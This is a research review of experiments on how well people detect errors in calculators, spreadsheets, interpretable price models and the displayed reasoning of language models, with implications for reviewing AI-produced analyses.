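An earlier study, *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (1996), tested probabilities more directly. In its two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Some of their probabilities were direct judgments, and others were calculated from their judgments about the components. The calculated probabilities were more accurate, and they were more consistent when students answered the questions again. The study attributes this to random errors cancelling out and to fewer extreme answers. However, neither experiment tested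 forecasts.

niplav (2024), who wrote the post, later changed their mind after testing GPT-4 on 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes became known after its training. When GPT-4 listed the necessary conditions and multiplied their probabilities, it scored −0.206 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, compared with −0.439 when it answered directly. But the instructions for direct answers allowed it to write only a number, so it may have done worse because it had no room to reason. niplav suspected this too, and thought it slightly more likely than not that telling the model to think step by step would work even better than multiplying the probabilities.

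These results contradict the claim that there is no evidence for decomposing probabilities, but they don't show that decomposition works in general. One reader of the forum post replied that the answer has to be "it depends", and MacGregor and Armstrong found the same for quantities.

### Groups that work through the parts together

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested decomposition in groups of four, which is closer to review because members see each other's numbers. Participants answered eight estimation questions alone, discussed four of them in a chatroom, then answered all eight alone again.

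In Study 1, 500 participants worked in groups that chose their own methods. Ten trained raters scored how much each conversation relied on decomposition and how much on exchanging and combining initial guesses. Groups that relied more on decomposition tended to make smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). These groups had not been more accurate beforehand, so the difference did not come from better estimators.

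Study 2 was a randomized experiment with 240 participants. The researchers told half the groups to break the problem into parts and the other half to combine their guesses. The groups that broke the problem into parts made errors that were 0.26 standard deviations smaller. If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen group from the first half would do better than one from the second about 57% of the time.

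In Study 3, all 160 participants were told to decompose the questions, half in groups and half alone. On the questions they worked through, the error fell by 0.69 standard deviations for those in groups and by 0.28 for those working alone. Nobody worked alone for the same time without decomposing, so some of the improvement among those working alone may have come from thinking about the question again.

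The researchers suggest that group members catch each other's mistakes. People in groups used phrases such as "too much", "too little" and "better" more often than people working alone, and more frequent use was associated with smaller errors afterward. This analysis was exploratory, and the same phrases did not predict accuracy in Study 1. Correcting someone's intermediate quantity can also make the answer worse. In the Obelisk conversation, someone objected that each floor must have closer to 15 steps, which raised the estimate from 200 to 300. The group settled on 250, which is further from the correct answer of 206 than the original estimate was.

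The three studies also can't show how well decomposition prevents very large errors. Before analyzing the answers, the researchers discarded any that were more than 2.5 times as far from the median as a typical answer. This is a common way to keep a few wild guesses from dominating an average, but it removes many of the errors that a sanity check is meant to catch.

### Comparisons that make large numbers familiar

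Restating a large number in familiar terms can also make it easier to judge. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, added short comparisons to numbers from news articles and tested them in three randomized online experiments with more than 3,200 participants. For example, Americans own almost 300 million firearms, or about one for every person in the country, according to a Microsoft article about the research. The comparisons made participants substantially better at remembering numbers they had read, estimating numbers they had not, and detecting errors in numbers the researchers had altered.

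The last result matters most here because these participants were judging numbers that someone else had supplied. It also shows that a reviewer may be able to catch some errors without seeing how the system reached its answer. In the pants example from the detection model, the tenfold error gives an answer of 1.25 billion pairs a year. Dividing by the population gives five pairs per person each year, from American factories alone. A fair test of intermediate quantities should therefore compare them with both a final answer alone and a final answer put in context by a good comparison, such as the number per person.

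Later research examined which comparisons work best. In *To Put That in Perspective*, Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) studied comparisons of countries with US states and found that a familiar state and a simple multiple worked better than a more precise match, so Americans grasp Pakistan's area more easily as twice California's than as five times Georgia's. In *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-expression Strategies*, Hullman, Kim and colleagues (2018) built tools that automatically find everyday objects for such comparisons, such as a microwave oven for a weight of 28 pounds.

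Simple comparisons may be good enough. In *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) asked people to act as news editors and choose among comparisons for dollar amounts. One method divided the amount by the US population, so that $100 million became about 30 cents per person. Another searched more than ten thousand reference figures from Wikipedia for one that suited the sentence, such as the US military budget. On average, participants liked the two about equally, though different people preferred different kinds. Offering both, along with comparisons suggested by online workers, did better than any one method. The study measured preferences, so the more specific comparisons may still be better at exposing errors.

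Rounding helps too. In an experiment reported in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), people who read news stories with round numbers later approximated the precise values better than people who read the precise values themselves. An AI system could show a population as 250 million and keep the exact figure available for anyone who wants to redo the arithmetic.

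### Judging an answer that someone else produced

Most of these experiments measured how well people produce estimates, whereas a reviewer starts with an answer and has to decide whether to believe it. *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) studied a task closer to the reviewer's. Participants were given questions with a wrong answer attached and asked whether it was too high or too low. After four questions, they took a tutorial on breaking a question into parts they knew or could estimate, then wrote out such a breakdown for each of four more questions.

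Most people who took the tutorial learned to write usable breakdowns, but Lichtenstein and colleagues found that this barely improved their judgments. They were right 65% of the time before the tutorial and 69% after it, and guessing would have given 50%. Wrong beliefs about the facts in a breakdown could seriously bias the result. The detection model predicted a larger benefit for reviewers who multiply their own guesses, but it assumed that they know each part to within a factor of two and have the right formula.

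These participants had to think of the parts and supply every value themselves. A reviewer of an AI system's analysis can see the parts and their values, and only needs to notice a wrong value. This should be easier, though the reviewer may be more inclined to trust numbers that are already filled in.

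## Experiments on catching errors in calculators, spreadsheets and prediction models

A calculator shows only its answer, while a spreadsheet also shows the values that lead to it. Researchers have planted errors in both and counted how many people noticed. They have also given people a model that predicts apartment prices, showing some people how it calculates a price and others only the result.

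### A calculator that gave false answers

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) asked students to solve short math problems with an on-screen calculator, under the pretense of testing a tutoring program. In the first of three studies, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of the six problems for half of the 240 students. One problem asked how old a woman born in 1942 was in 1994. The other asked for the price of one credit hour if twelve cost $6,766. Some students saw these as word problems and others as bare arithmetic, such as 1,994 minus 1,942. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they typed the calculation in again or entered the correct answer despite what the calculator showed.

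Few did, so in the second study the researchers made these false answers 120% too high, or 2.2 times the correct value. In pilot tests, errors of 30%, 60% and 90% had raised little suspicion. They also added two false answers that each broke a basic rule of arithmetic. One gave a negative product for two negative numbers, and the other gave 3.45 as the product of two numbers below one. The third study repeated the second with a prize for good performance.

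| Problem | Correct answer | False answer | Calculator users who showed suspicion | The same, with a prize on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in 1994 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | Not tested |
| Price of a credit hour | $563.83 | $648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | Not tested |
| Age in 1994 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Price of a credit hour | $563.83 | About $1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
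| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages here come from the paper's counts. It prints 38% for the credit hour with a prize, but 28 of 94 is 30%.

Missing a 15% error matters little because it would change few decisions, but missing the larger errors is harder to excuse. When no prize was offered, 39% of those who used the calculator accepted 114, though they had just typed in the two years and could have subtracted them in their heads. The credit-hour results are close to the detection model's prediction that a reviewer who knows a price to within a factor of 2 would query an error of this size about 21% of the time. The students did so 15% of the time without a prize and 30% with one.

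The wording of the problem mattered a great deal when the errors were large. LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies and found that raising the error from 15% to 120% increased suspicion among students who had the word problems, but not significantly among those who had bare numbers. An answer of 114 is unremarkable for a subtraction but almost impossible for a woman's age. This is good evidence for showing what a number stands for, and in what unit, even when the reviewer sees nothing else.

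In all three studies, more numerate students were more likely to become suspicious, although they used the calculator just as readily as less numerate students. Making students wait four seconds for each answer, which might have prompted them to estimate it first, had no detectable effect. The prize raised scores on the other math questions but did not significantly increase suspicion. However, the prize was small, averaging about 50 cents per student (12 gift cards worth $5 each for 122 students).

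Students whose calculators gave correct answers almost never repeated a calculation, so there were few false alarms. Most of them seem not to have routinely compared the answer with an expectation, which is a more basic problem than having a vague expectation. The detection model's rates will therefore be too high for people who are not looking for errors.

### Inspecting a spreadsheet

Participants in spreadsheet experiments usually look for errors, because that is their task. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, under a procedure meant to prevent haste. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three and found 83%. But no group found an error that all its members had missed on their own, and one group missed an error that a member had found.

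If each student had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, at least one of the three would have found 95% of them. The groups did worse mainly because people tended to miss the same errors. A second reviewer who reads the same display in the same way therefore catches fewer additional errors than one might expect. It may be better for the second reviewer to use a different method, such as estimating the total independently.

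Other laboratory results are similar. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) reports a pooled detection rate of 63% across eight experiments with 982 participants. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports a rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

These averages combine very different kinds of error. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) summarizes a 2004 thesis by Warren Anderson, in which 65 people with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They found 37% overall. More than half noticed that a formula left out a variable, but only 38% noticed a formula that added instead of multiplying, 32% noticed a typing error in the data,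 and 15% noticed a number stored as text.

The typing error is the closest of these to a wrong intermediate quantity, because it was visible without opening a formula. Its low detection rate is discouraging, but an extra zero in a salary stands out more than two swapped digits. Detection rates for whole spreadsheets also count minor errors, including spelling mistakes in some experiments. The rate for errors of a factor of two or more could be considerably higher than 63%, though the calculator results suggest that it would still be well below 100%.

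### Do formulas help?

Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, compared ways of displaying the same calculation. They asked 113 MBA students to find eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet, which each student saw in one of five formats:

- values on a screen
- values on a screen, with the formulas available
- values on paper
- values on paper, with a separate list of formulas
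- values on paper, with each formula in small type directly under its value

The students found about half of the errors. Those who could see formulas found no more than those who could not, and printing the formulas under the values did not help either. Students found more errors on paper than on a screen. *An experimental study of spreadsheet presentation and error detection* (1996), the conference version of the study, calls the screen formats clearly inferior with or without formulas. But the students who used paper also took longer, so they may have found more because they read more carefully.

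The lack of benefit from formulas is surprising, since some errors are much easier to see in a formula than in its result. One possible reason is that students can find many errors in a one-page spreadsheet without formulas, for example by adding up a column and getting a different total. The groups also had only about 23 students each, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

All five groups saw every value in the spreadsheet, so we cannot use the experiment to judge whether showing intermediate quantities helps. Participants gained little or nothing from also seeing the formulas. This weakens the case for always displaying formulas or code, at least for short and simple calculations. Formulas or code might help more in a long analysis, because a reviewer cannot easily guess how its values fit together.

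In an exploratory analysis, Galletta and colleagues also found signs that students who saw the formulas under the values reported fewer correct items as errors. The result needs confirmation, but it is plausible because a reader who doubts a value can look just below it to see where it came from. If it holds, placing formulas under values could save reviewers time even if it doesn't help them catch more errors.

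### Names in place of cell references

A spreadsheet formula normally refers to cells by position, so the formula for net income might be A40 − D69. Excel also lets users name the cells and write grossIncome − tax. Microsoft and several textbook writers and trainers have recommended naming cells because it makes formulas easier to read. A formula with named cells resembles a language model's explanation of a calculation in words.

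McKeever, McDaid and Bishop (2009), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Impact of Named Ranges*, found no experiments behind the advice to use named ranges in spreadsheets and ran one. They gave 21 computing students a spreadsheet that used names throughout and contained 42 planted errors. These students corrected 44% of the errors in formulas. The comparison group, 34 accounting and finance students from *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), had corrected 63% in the same spreadsheet without names. The two groups did almost equally well on other kinds of error, so it is unlikely that one was simply more able. But the researchers had not assigned students at random, and the spreadsheet's 152 names were far more than most people would use.

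McKeever and McDaid (2010), in *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Debugging Performance?*, corrected both problems by assigning 29 students at random and cutting the number of range names to 12. Students whose spreadsheets used range names corrected 59% of the errors, and those without corrected 66%. If names made no difference, a gap this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 20.

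One formula added subtotals A, B and B instead of A, B and C. Only 36% of students given names corrected this mistake, compared with 70% of those without, even though names should make it obvious. Names did help with another error, in which two names were in the wrong order, so results for single errors in such small groups are unreliable. Stronger evidence comes from errors in formulas that contained no names. Students given names did worse on these too, correcting 71%, compared with 83% for the other students. McKeever and McDaid think names give people more to remember and make them too confident.

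*Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time* (2011) reports a later experiment in which range names did not make people faster or more accurate at writing formulas either. All of these participants were novices, and professionals who use names every day may find them more helpful.

Words helped the students with the false calculator but not the students with named cells, perhaps because the word problems told students what the answer meant, whereas the names replaced the cell references that students needed to trace a calculation. A name can also sound right but refer to the wrong cells. In the 2009 spreadsheet, a formula for the sum of fixed expenses used a sensible name that covered the wrong range. An AI system that labels its intermediate quantities should therefore show each label next to the value and its source, not in place of them.

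### A price model with its workings on view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression model, which multiplies each input by a fixed amount and adds up the results. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

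The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants saw only its prediction or also the weight it gave each input. All these participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for almost every apartment, the same predicted price, so any difference between their groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model. The first two experiments also included a group with no model.

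In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. On the ordinary apartments, they did better than people without a model, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. People who saw the workings of a two-input model were best at guessing their model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of an eight-input model.

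The two odd apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model priced them too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the apartment with three bathrooms, which the researchers invented, the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who saw the workings should have been able to notice this, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who saw only the result. For the apartment with two bathrooms, which was real, people who saw the workings were also further from the actual sale price, and people with no model came closest to it.

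The second experiment, with 750 people, ruled out the possibility that New York prices had confused participants. The researchers divided the prices by ten, to bring them near the national median, and got almost the same results. In both experiments, the people who saw the workings of the eight-input model were also the least accurate on ordinary apartments, both at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. This comparison was not preregistered, but it suggests that each additional number on display makes people less accurate.

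### Drawing attention to the unusual input

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, those who saw the workings corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who did not. The result fits the earlier advice that reviewers should write down rough values before opening an analysis. However, it does not isolate the effect of estimating first, because the experiment also differed from the first two in other ways. For example, participants in the first two had to guess the model's prediction, which may have anchored their own estimates.

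Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the model had distracted people from the strange layout of the apartments. To test this, they ran a fourth experiment with 800 people and the two-input model. Half of the participants saw a red message above each odd apartment that pointed out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and another line that asked them to take this into account.

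Without the message, people who saw the model's workings were again worse at correcting it than people who didn't. The message moved people's estimates further from the inflated predictions, and showing the workings then no longer made a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases and hiding the workings until someone asks for them.

The message was more reliable than a real warning could be, since the researchers wrote it knowing exactly where the model failed. Software that flags unusual inputs would miss some bad predictions and flag some good ones. Still, the experiment shows that people could use the number of bathrooms, which had always been on the page, once they noticed it.

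These experiments are the strongest evidence that showing a calculation can make errors harder to catch, but they tested a kind of error that intermediate quantities seldom reveal. The model lacked a term to reduce the value of extra bathrooms in a small apartment, but every number displayed was correct, and so was the arithmetic. If the model had used the wrong floor area, people who saw the workings could have compared it with the area in the listing, but the experiments included no mistakes like that. The results therefore give good reason to expect harm from showing the calculation when the method is wrong, but provide little evidence about its effect when the inputs or arithmetic are wrong.

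### Simple displays can invite too much trust

People may follow a model too closely because they trust it too much or because their own beliefs agree with it. Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, tried to separate these possibilities. They compared the decisions people made using a hidden model with those made using a readable one, controlled for people's prior beliefs, and measured how much reliance would have been rational given the information people had. Readable models could lead to overreliance, and the amount varied between models that seemed equally easy to read.

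In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model in two equivalent formats. One was a set of logical conditions, any of which was enough for a positive answer. The other was a score that added up points. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the score used decimals instead of whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the logical conditions.

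This complicates the advice to round intermediate quantities, because a very tidy calculation may look more trustworthy than it is. The experiment concerned the points in a scoring rule, not measured quantities such as a population, so it is too early to conclude that AI systems should display awkward decimals. But given its result, designers cannot assume that the easiest display to read will also help people catch the most errors.

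### The cost of checking

Experiments support Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation helps only if it makes an answer easier to verify. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will skip both and accept the AI's answer.

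The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI system named an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path to that exit passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the mistake. They measured how often people accepted a wrong exit.

Drawing the path on the maze made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest size, 50 by 50 squares, where the path saved the most work, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the answer.

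Another group received the same path as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right". This group accepted about as many wrong exits as people who received no explanation. The list contained everything needed to find the mistake, but participants had to trace each step on the maze themselves. A paragraph of reasoning about a cost estimate can require similar work if the reader has to find the numbers and match them with a source.

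The researchers then made the errors as obvious as they could by coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but each judged only three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could still be a few percent. The display also required the location of the error, which an AI system often can't identify. A system that could reliably mark its own wrong step could usually correct it. But separate software could highlight mismatched units, or a total that does not equal the sum of its parts, for the reviewer to check.

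Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested the effect of money. They paid 114 people working on the largest mazes either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and people accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. The prize in the calculator study did not make students more suspicious. The maze participants had seen the AI system make mistakes during their training, so they knew that checking could be worthwhile. The students had no particular reason to think that a calculator would be wrong, and a reward for accuracy doesn't help much if people see no reason to check.

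Errors in a maze solution are easy to recognize because a path through a wall is certainly wrong, but a reviewer who sees an odd hourly rate has to decide whether it is odd enough to investigate. The maze results support displays that reduce the work of checking, but they probably overstate how many errors such displays would catch in a forecast or a budget.

### Real errors and working reviewers

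Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. People who invent errors tend to choose simple ones, according to the software research that Aurigemma and Panko review. For their own study, they used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors while projecting a company's income. They gave each spreadsheet to another student, whom they told only that it might or might not contain errors.

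These inspectors found 56% of the errors, not much below the rates for planted ones. Knowing for certain that errors are present may therefore affect detection less than one might fear. But the inspectors were still told to look for errors and had nothing else to do with the spreadsheet. A manager who opens an AI-written forecast to use it is in a different position, perhaps closer to that of the students with the false calculator.

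The type of error made more difference. The inspectors found 69% of execution errors, in which the author had the right plan but typed the wrong thing, and 48% of planning errors, in which the plan itself was wrong. Planning errors made up 84% of the total. A wrong plan may not produce a strange number, so if AI systems also make mostly planning errors, displaying intermediate quantities will help less than experiments with planted slips suggest.

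Tests on planted errors can make checking software look more effective than it is on natural errors. In an earlier study that Aurigemma and Panko describe, the best checking program detected 84% of 17 planted errors. When Aurigemma and Panko tried two programs on the students' natural errors, the programs gave a useful warning in 5 of 970 opportunities. These were different programs from those in the earlier study, and only some of their functions were used, which may explain part of the gap but hardly all of it.

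It is unclear whether professionals would do better than students. Experience with spreadsheets may not help much. Panko cites a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which more experienced people inspected a spreadsheet faster but found no more errors. Expertise in a subject does not prevent overreliance either. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI system that sometimes explained its advice. The study found that explanations in words led them to rely on the system too much. But reading an X-ray is very different from checking a budget. An accountant who knows what the firm paid for rent last year has a precise expectation that no student in these experiments had.

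The length of the task could bias the results in either direction. Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that experiments often give people a long series of similar decisions, which may make them complacent. Someone reviewing one important analysis might be more careful. But participants who check a single page or a dozen apartments have far less to read than many real analyses contain. Aurigemma and Panko estimate from experience that commercial spreadsheet inspections take a team of three to five people about 50 hours each. Few people will spend that long checking an analysis that an AI system produced in minutes.

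None of these experiments planted a gross error in an intermediate quantity of a calculation with several steps, then compared people who saw only the final figure with people who also saw the intermediate quantities. The spreadsheet experiments showed the values to everyone, and the price experiments hid the workings from some people but did not put a wrong number in the workings. In a simple direct test, researchers could give managers short cost estimates, multiply one input by ten in some of them, and vary whether the inputs appear. The managers' detection rate would be closer to that of ordinary use if they believed they were choosing between budgets and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes.

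## Experiments on checking the reasoning that language models display

Since 2025, several research groups have shown people answers from language models, some of them wrong, along with the models' reasoning, and tested how well people judge the answers. The previous experiments used spreadsheets and price models that did not come from language models.

An experiment can show whether displayed reasoning helps people catch errors only if some participants see the answer alone. If everyone sees the steps, the experiment can only compare ways of displaying them. The results also depend on whether participants know enough to check the steps, because those who don't can only judge how convincing the reasoning sounds.

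*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports a survey of nine users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they review the reasoning traces sometimes or often. The researchers recruited them for their familiarity with these models, so ordinary users probably read traces less. Most of the experiments ask participants to judge the answer or its reasoning, so the results show which errors people can catch when they are looking for them.

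### Arithmetic that students could check

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing intermediate quantities. In the experiment, 125 undergraduates each judged ten worked solutions to arithmetic word problems written for schoolchildren. Each solution had four to seven steps. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong calculation, a wrong unit conversion, a wrong value taken from the problem or a missing step. Students who called a solution incorrect had to name the faulty step.

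The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays of the same reasoning. One was plain text in paragraphs. Another showed the text one step at a time, with the important numbers in color. A third looked like computer code, with a line for each calculation and a panel that tracked the values. The last was a graph. Each node held a number from the problem, an intermediate value or the final result, and the links showed the operations.

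In one of the study's examples, the problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. A graph of the solution could lead from the tile counts to a width of 60 inches and a length of 120 inches, then to 5 feet and 10 feet, and finally to 50 square feet. If a system instead multiplied 60 by 120 to get 7,200 square inches, but then divided by 12 rather than 144, its answer would be 600 square feet, the size of a small apartment. The graph would show the faulty conversion as a single link between 7,200 and 600.

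| Display | Correct judgments | Faulty step named correctly | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code with tracked values | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three new displays did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, so the graph may be no better than the other two.

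The share of correct judgments is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. A display that only made students more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores. Each student also judged just one correct solution, too few to measure false alarms well. The results for naming the faulty step are more convincing, because students can't identify the step through suspicion alone, and a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time.

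The paper also reports the same test statistic, 13.12, for three outcomes: correct judgments, faulty steps named and time taken. This is almost certainly a copying mistake. The value looks especially unlikely for time, because the group averages differed by at most seven seconds, while the standard deviation was about 40 seconds. The comparisons between pairs of displays have separate values, so the main finding may well hold, but the overall tests need correcting.

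Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays for any single type of error. They conclude that the benefit extends across types, but each student saw each type only once, so there were about 31 judgments per type for each display. That is too few to tell whether the graph helps people catch wrong calculations and unit conversions, the errors most relevant to a sanity check, or mainly helps them catch other errors.

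More importantly, every student saw every step, so the experiment tested how to lay out intermediate values, not whether to show them. The three new displays also put a summary of the problem's numbers beside the solution and gave each number a consistent color, so students could compare a value with its source without searching for it. This may have helped them more than the graph did. That would fit the spreadsheet results, which favored showing a value together with its source. The students could also have solved the problems themselves, whereas many people who review a forecast or a cost estimate could not have produced it.

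### One problem in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that simple steps worked better than more elaborate ones. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 answer the same problems under six different sets of instructions. It reasoned in plain steps, divided the problem into subproblems, wrote a plan before carrying it out, filled in a general template, or produced several lines of reasoning and took a vote. The last set asked for the answer directly and produced only brief reasoning. The researchers then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions.

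The researchers recruited the 50 participants in university classes. Each participant checked one arithmetic problem, factual question or logic puzzle for errors, and saw it in all six formats, some with errors and some without.

| Format | Errors noticed | Faulty step named, among those who chose a step | False alarms | Votes for most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
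| Subproblems | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Near-bare answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |

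Participants noticed almost every error in every format, probably because they saw the same problem six times. Anyone who had already read a correct solution knew what the numbers should be when they came to a faulty one. This suggests that a useful way to review AI work is to ask for a second analysis by a different method and compare the numbers. But it also means the experiment could hardly detect a difference in how well the formats expose errors to someone who reads only one solution. The near-bare answers don't provide an answer-only comparison either, because they still contained steps that participants could name as faulty.

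The formats differed much more in whether participants could find the faulty step. The paper reports no significance tests, but its counts allow a rough one. If we treat the judgments as independent, a gap as large as the one between plain steps and plans would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference in false alarms between plain steps and subproblems (two against five) is much weaker evidence, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The subproblem and template formats also had a different mix of tasks, because the researchers planted errors for the factual questions only in these two formats.

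Lim and colleagues emphasize that people's preferences did not match their performance. Plans received the most votes for overall helpfulness, although participants often blamed the wrong step when reading plans. Subproblems received the most votes for making it easy to see where the reasoning went wrong (13, against 10 for plain steps). But participants were partly right about what helped them, since 16 said that plain steps made incorrect reasoning easiest to detect, compared with 9 for subproblems.

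In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model label each part of its reasoning as, for example, a fact, a premise or a partial result. Users can click on a part to see which earlier parts it depends on. They can also correct a step, and the model then redoes only the steps after it. Participants rated this display as more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text. It seems well suited to calculations, but high ratings don't show that people catch more errors.

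### Sound steps with a wrong conclusion, and the reverse

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the conclusion and left the steps intact, whereas the planted-error experiments described so far had the mistake in the steps. They gave 24 people, most of whom did analytical work in fields such as finance and healthcare, 15 ChatGPT responses to questions from a critical-thinking test. Each response was a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes or no. The researchers made the final answer wrong in seven of them, so a participant who followed the reasoning could see that the answer did not fit.

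| Length of response | Wrong responses rejected | Right responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. Participants rejected correct short responses slightly more often than incorrect ones, so their judgments of short responses were no better than guessing. They did best with medium-length responses, but this is weak evidence for an ideal trace length, because the researchers sorted 15 responses by length instead of writing the same response at three lengths. Each group had only two or three wrong responses on average, and some questions may have been easier than others. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 36% to 71% for medium responses and 17% to 49% for long ones. The longest response was only 150 words, far shorter than many reasoning traces.

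Participants often accepted a conclusion that contradicted the steps just above it. Some noticed the problem, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But an early look at the written comments suggests that participants often trusted the steps and still deferred to the conclusion. A reviewer could similarly approve a list of sensible subtotals without noticing that they don't add up to the total.

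In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each put six factual questions to a language model and decided whether to accept its answers. They accepted 94% of the answers when the reasoning shown was correct and 86% when it contained an error. A visible mistake therefore did little to reduce acceptance, perhaps because many participants already knew the answer. The 86% doesn't measure how many errors people missed, because a participant could spot an error and still be right to accept the answer. In the paper's example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California, but the model still correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast.

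A closing sentence about the model's confidence mattered at least as much. Participants accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended by expressing certainty and 84% when it ended by expressing doubt. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared immediately, after a short delay or only when participants clicked a button.

Park and colleagues asked participants to judge reasoning about moral scenarios, and also varied the tone of that reasoning. Confident wording reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 40%, without changing how much they said they trusted the system. A table of values with units contains no confident wording, which may give it a modest advantage over prose. The researchers also examined unaltered reasoning from six models that process both images and text. Omissions were the most common flaw in that reasoning, and participants in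 the main experiment noticed omissions less often than any other flaw. Experiments that plant equal numbers of each type of error may therefore overestimate how many real errors people would catch.

### Solving problems with and without a trace

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logic questions of the kind used for admission to American law schools. Participants had help from a chatbot that answered five of the ten correctly. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. A second group also saw a summary of its reasoning, as users of several commercial chatbots do. A third group saw the full reasoning trace and had to click a button to see the answer.

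| What the chatbot displayed | Questions answered correctly | Participants' own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |
| Full trace, then answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |

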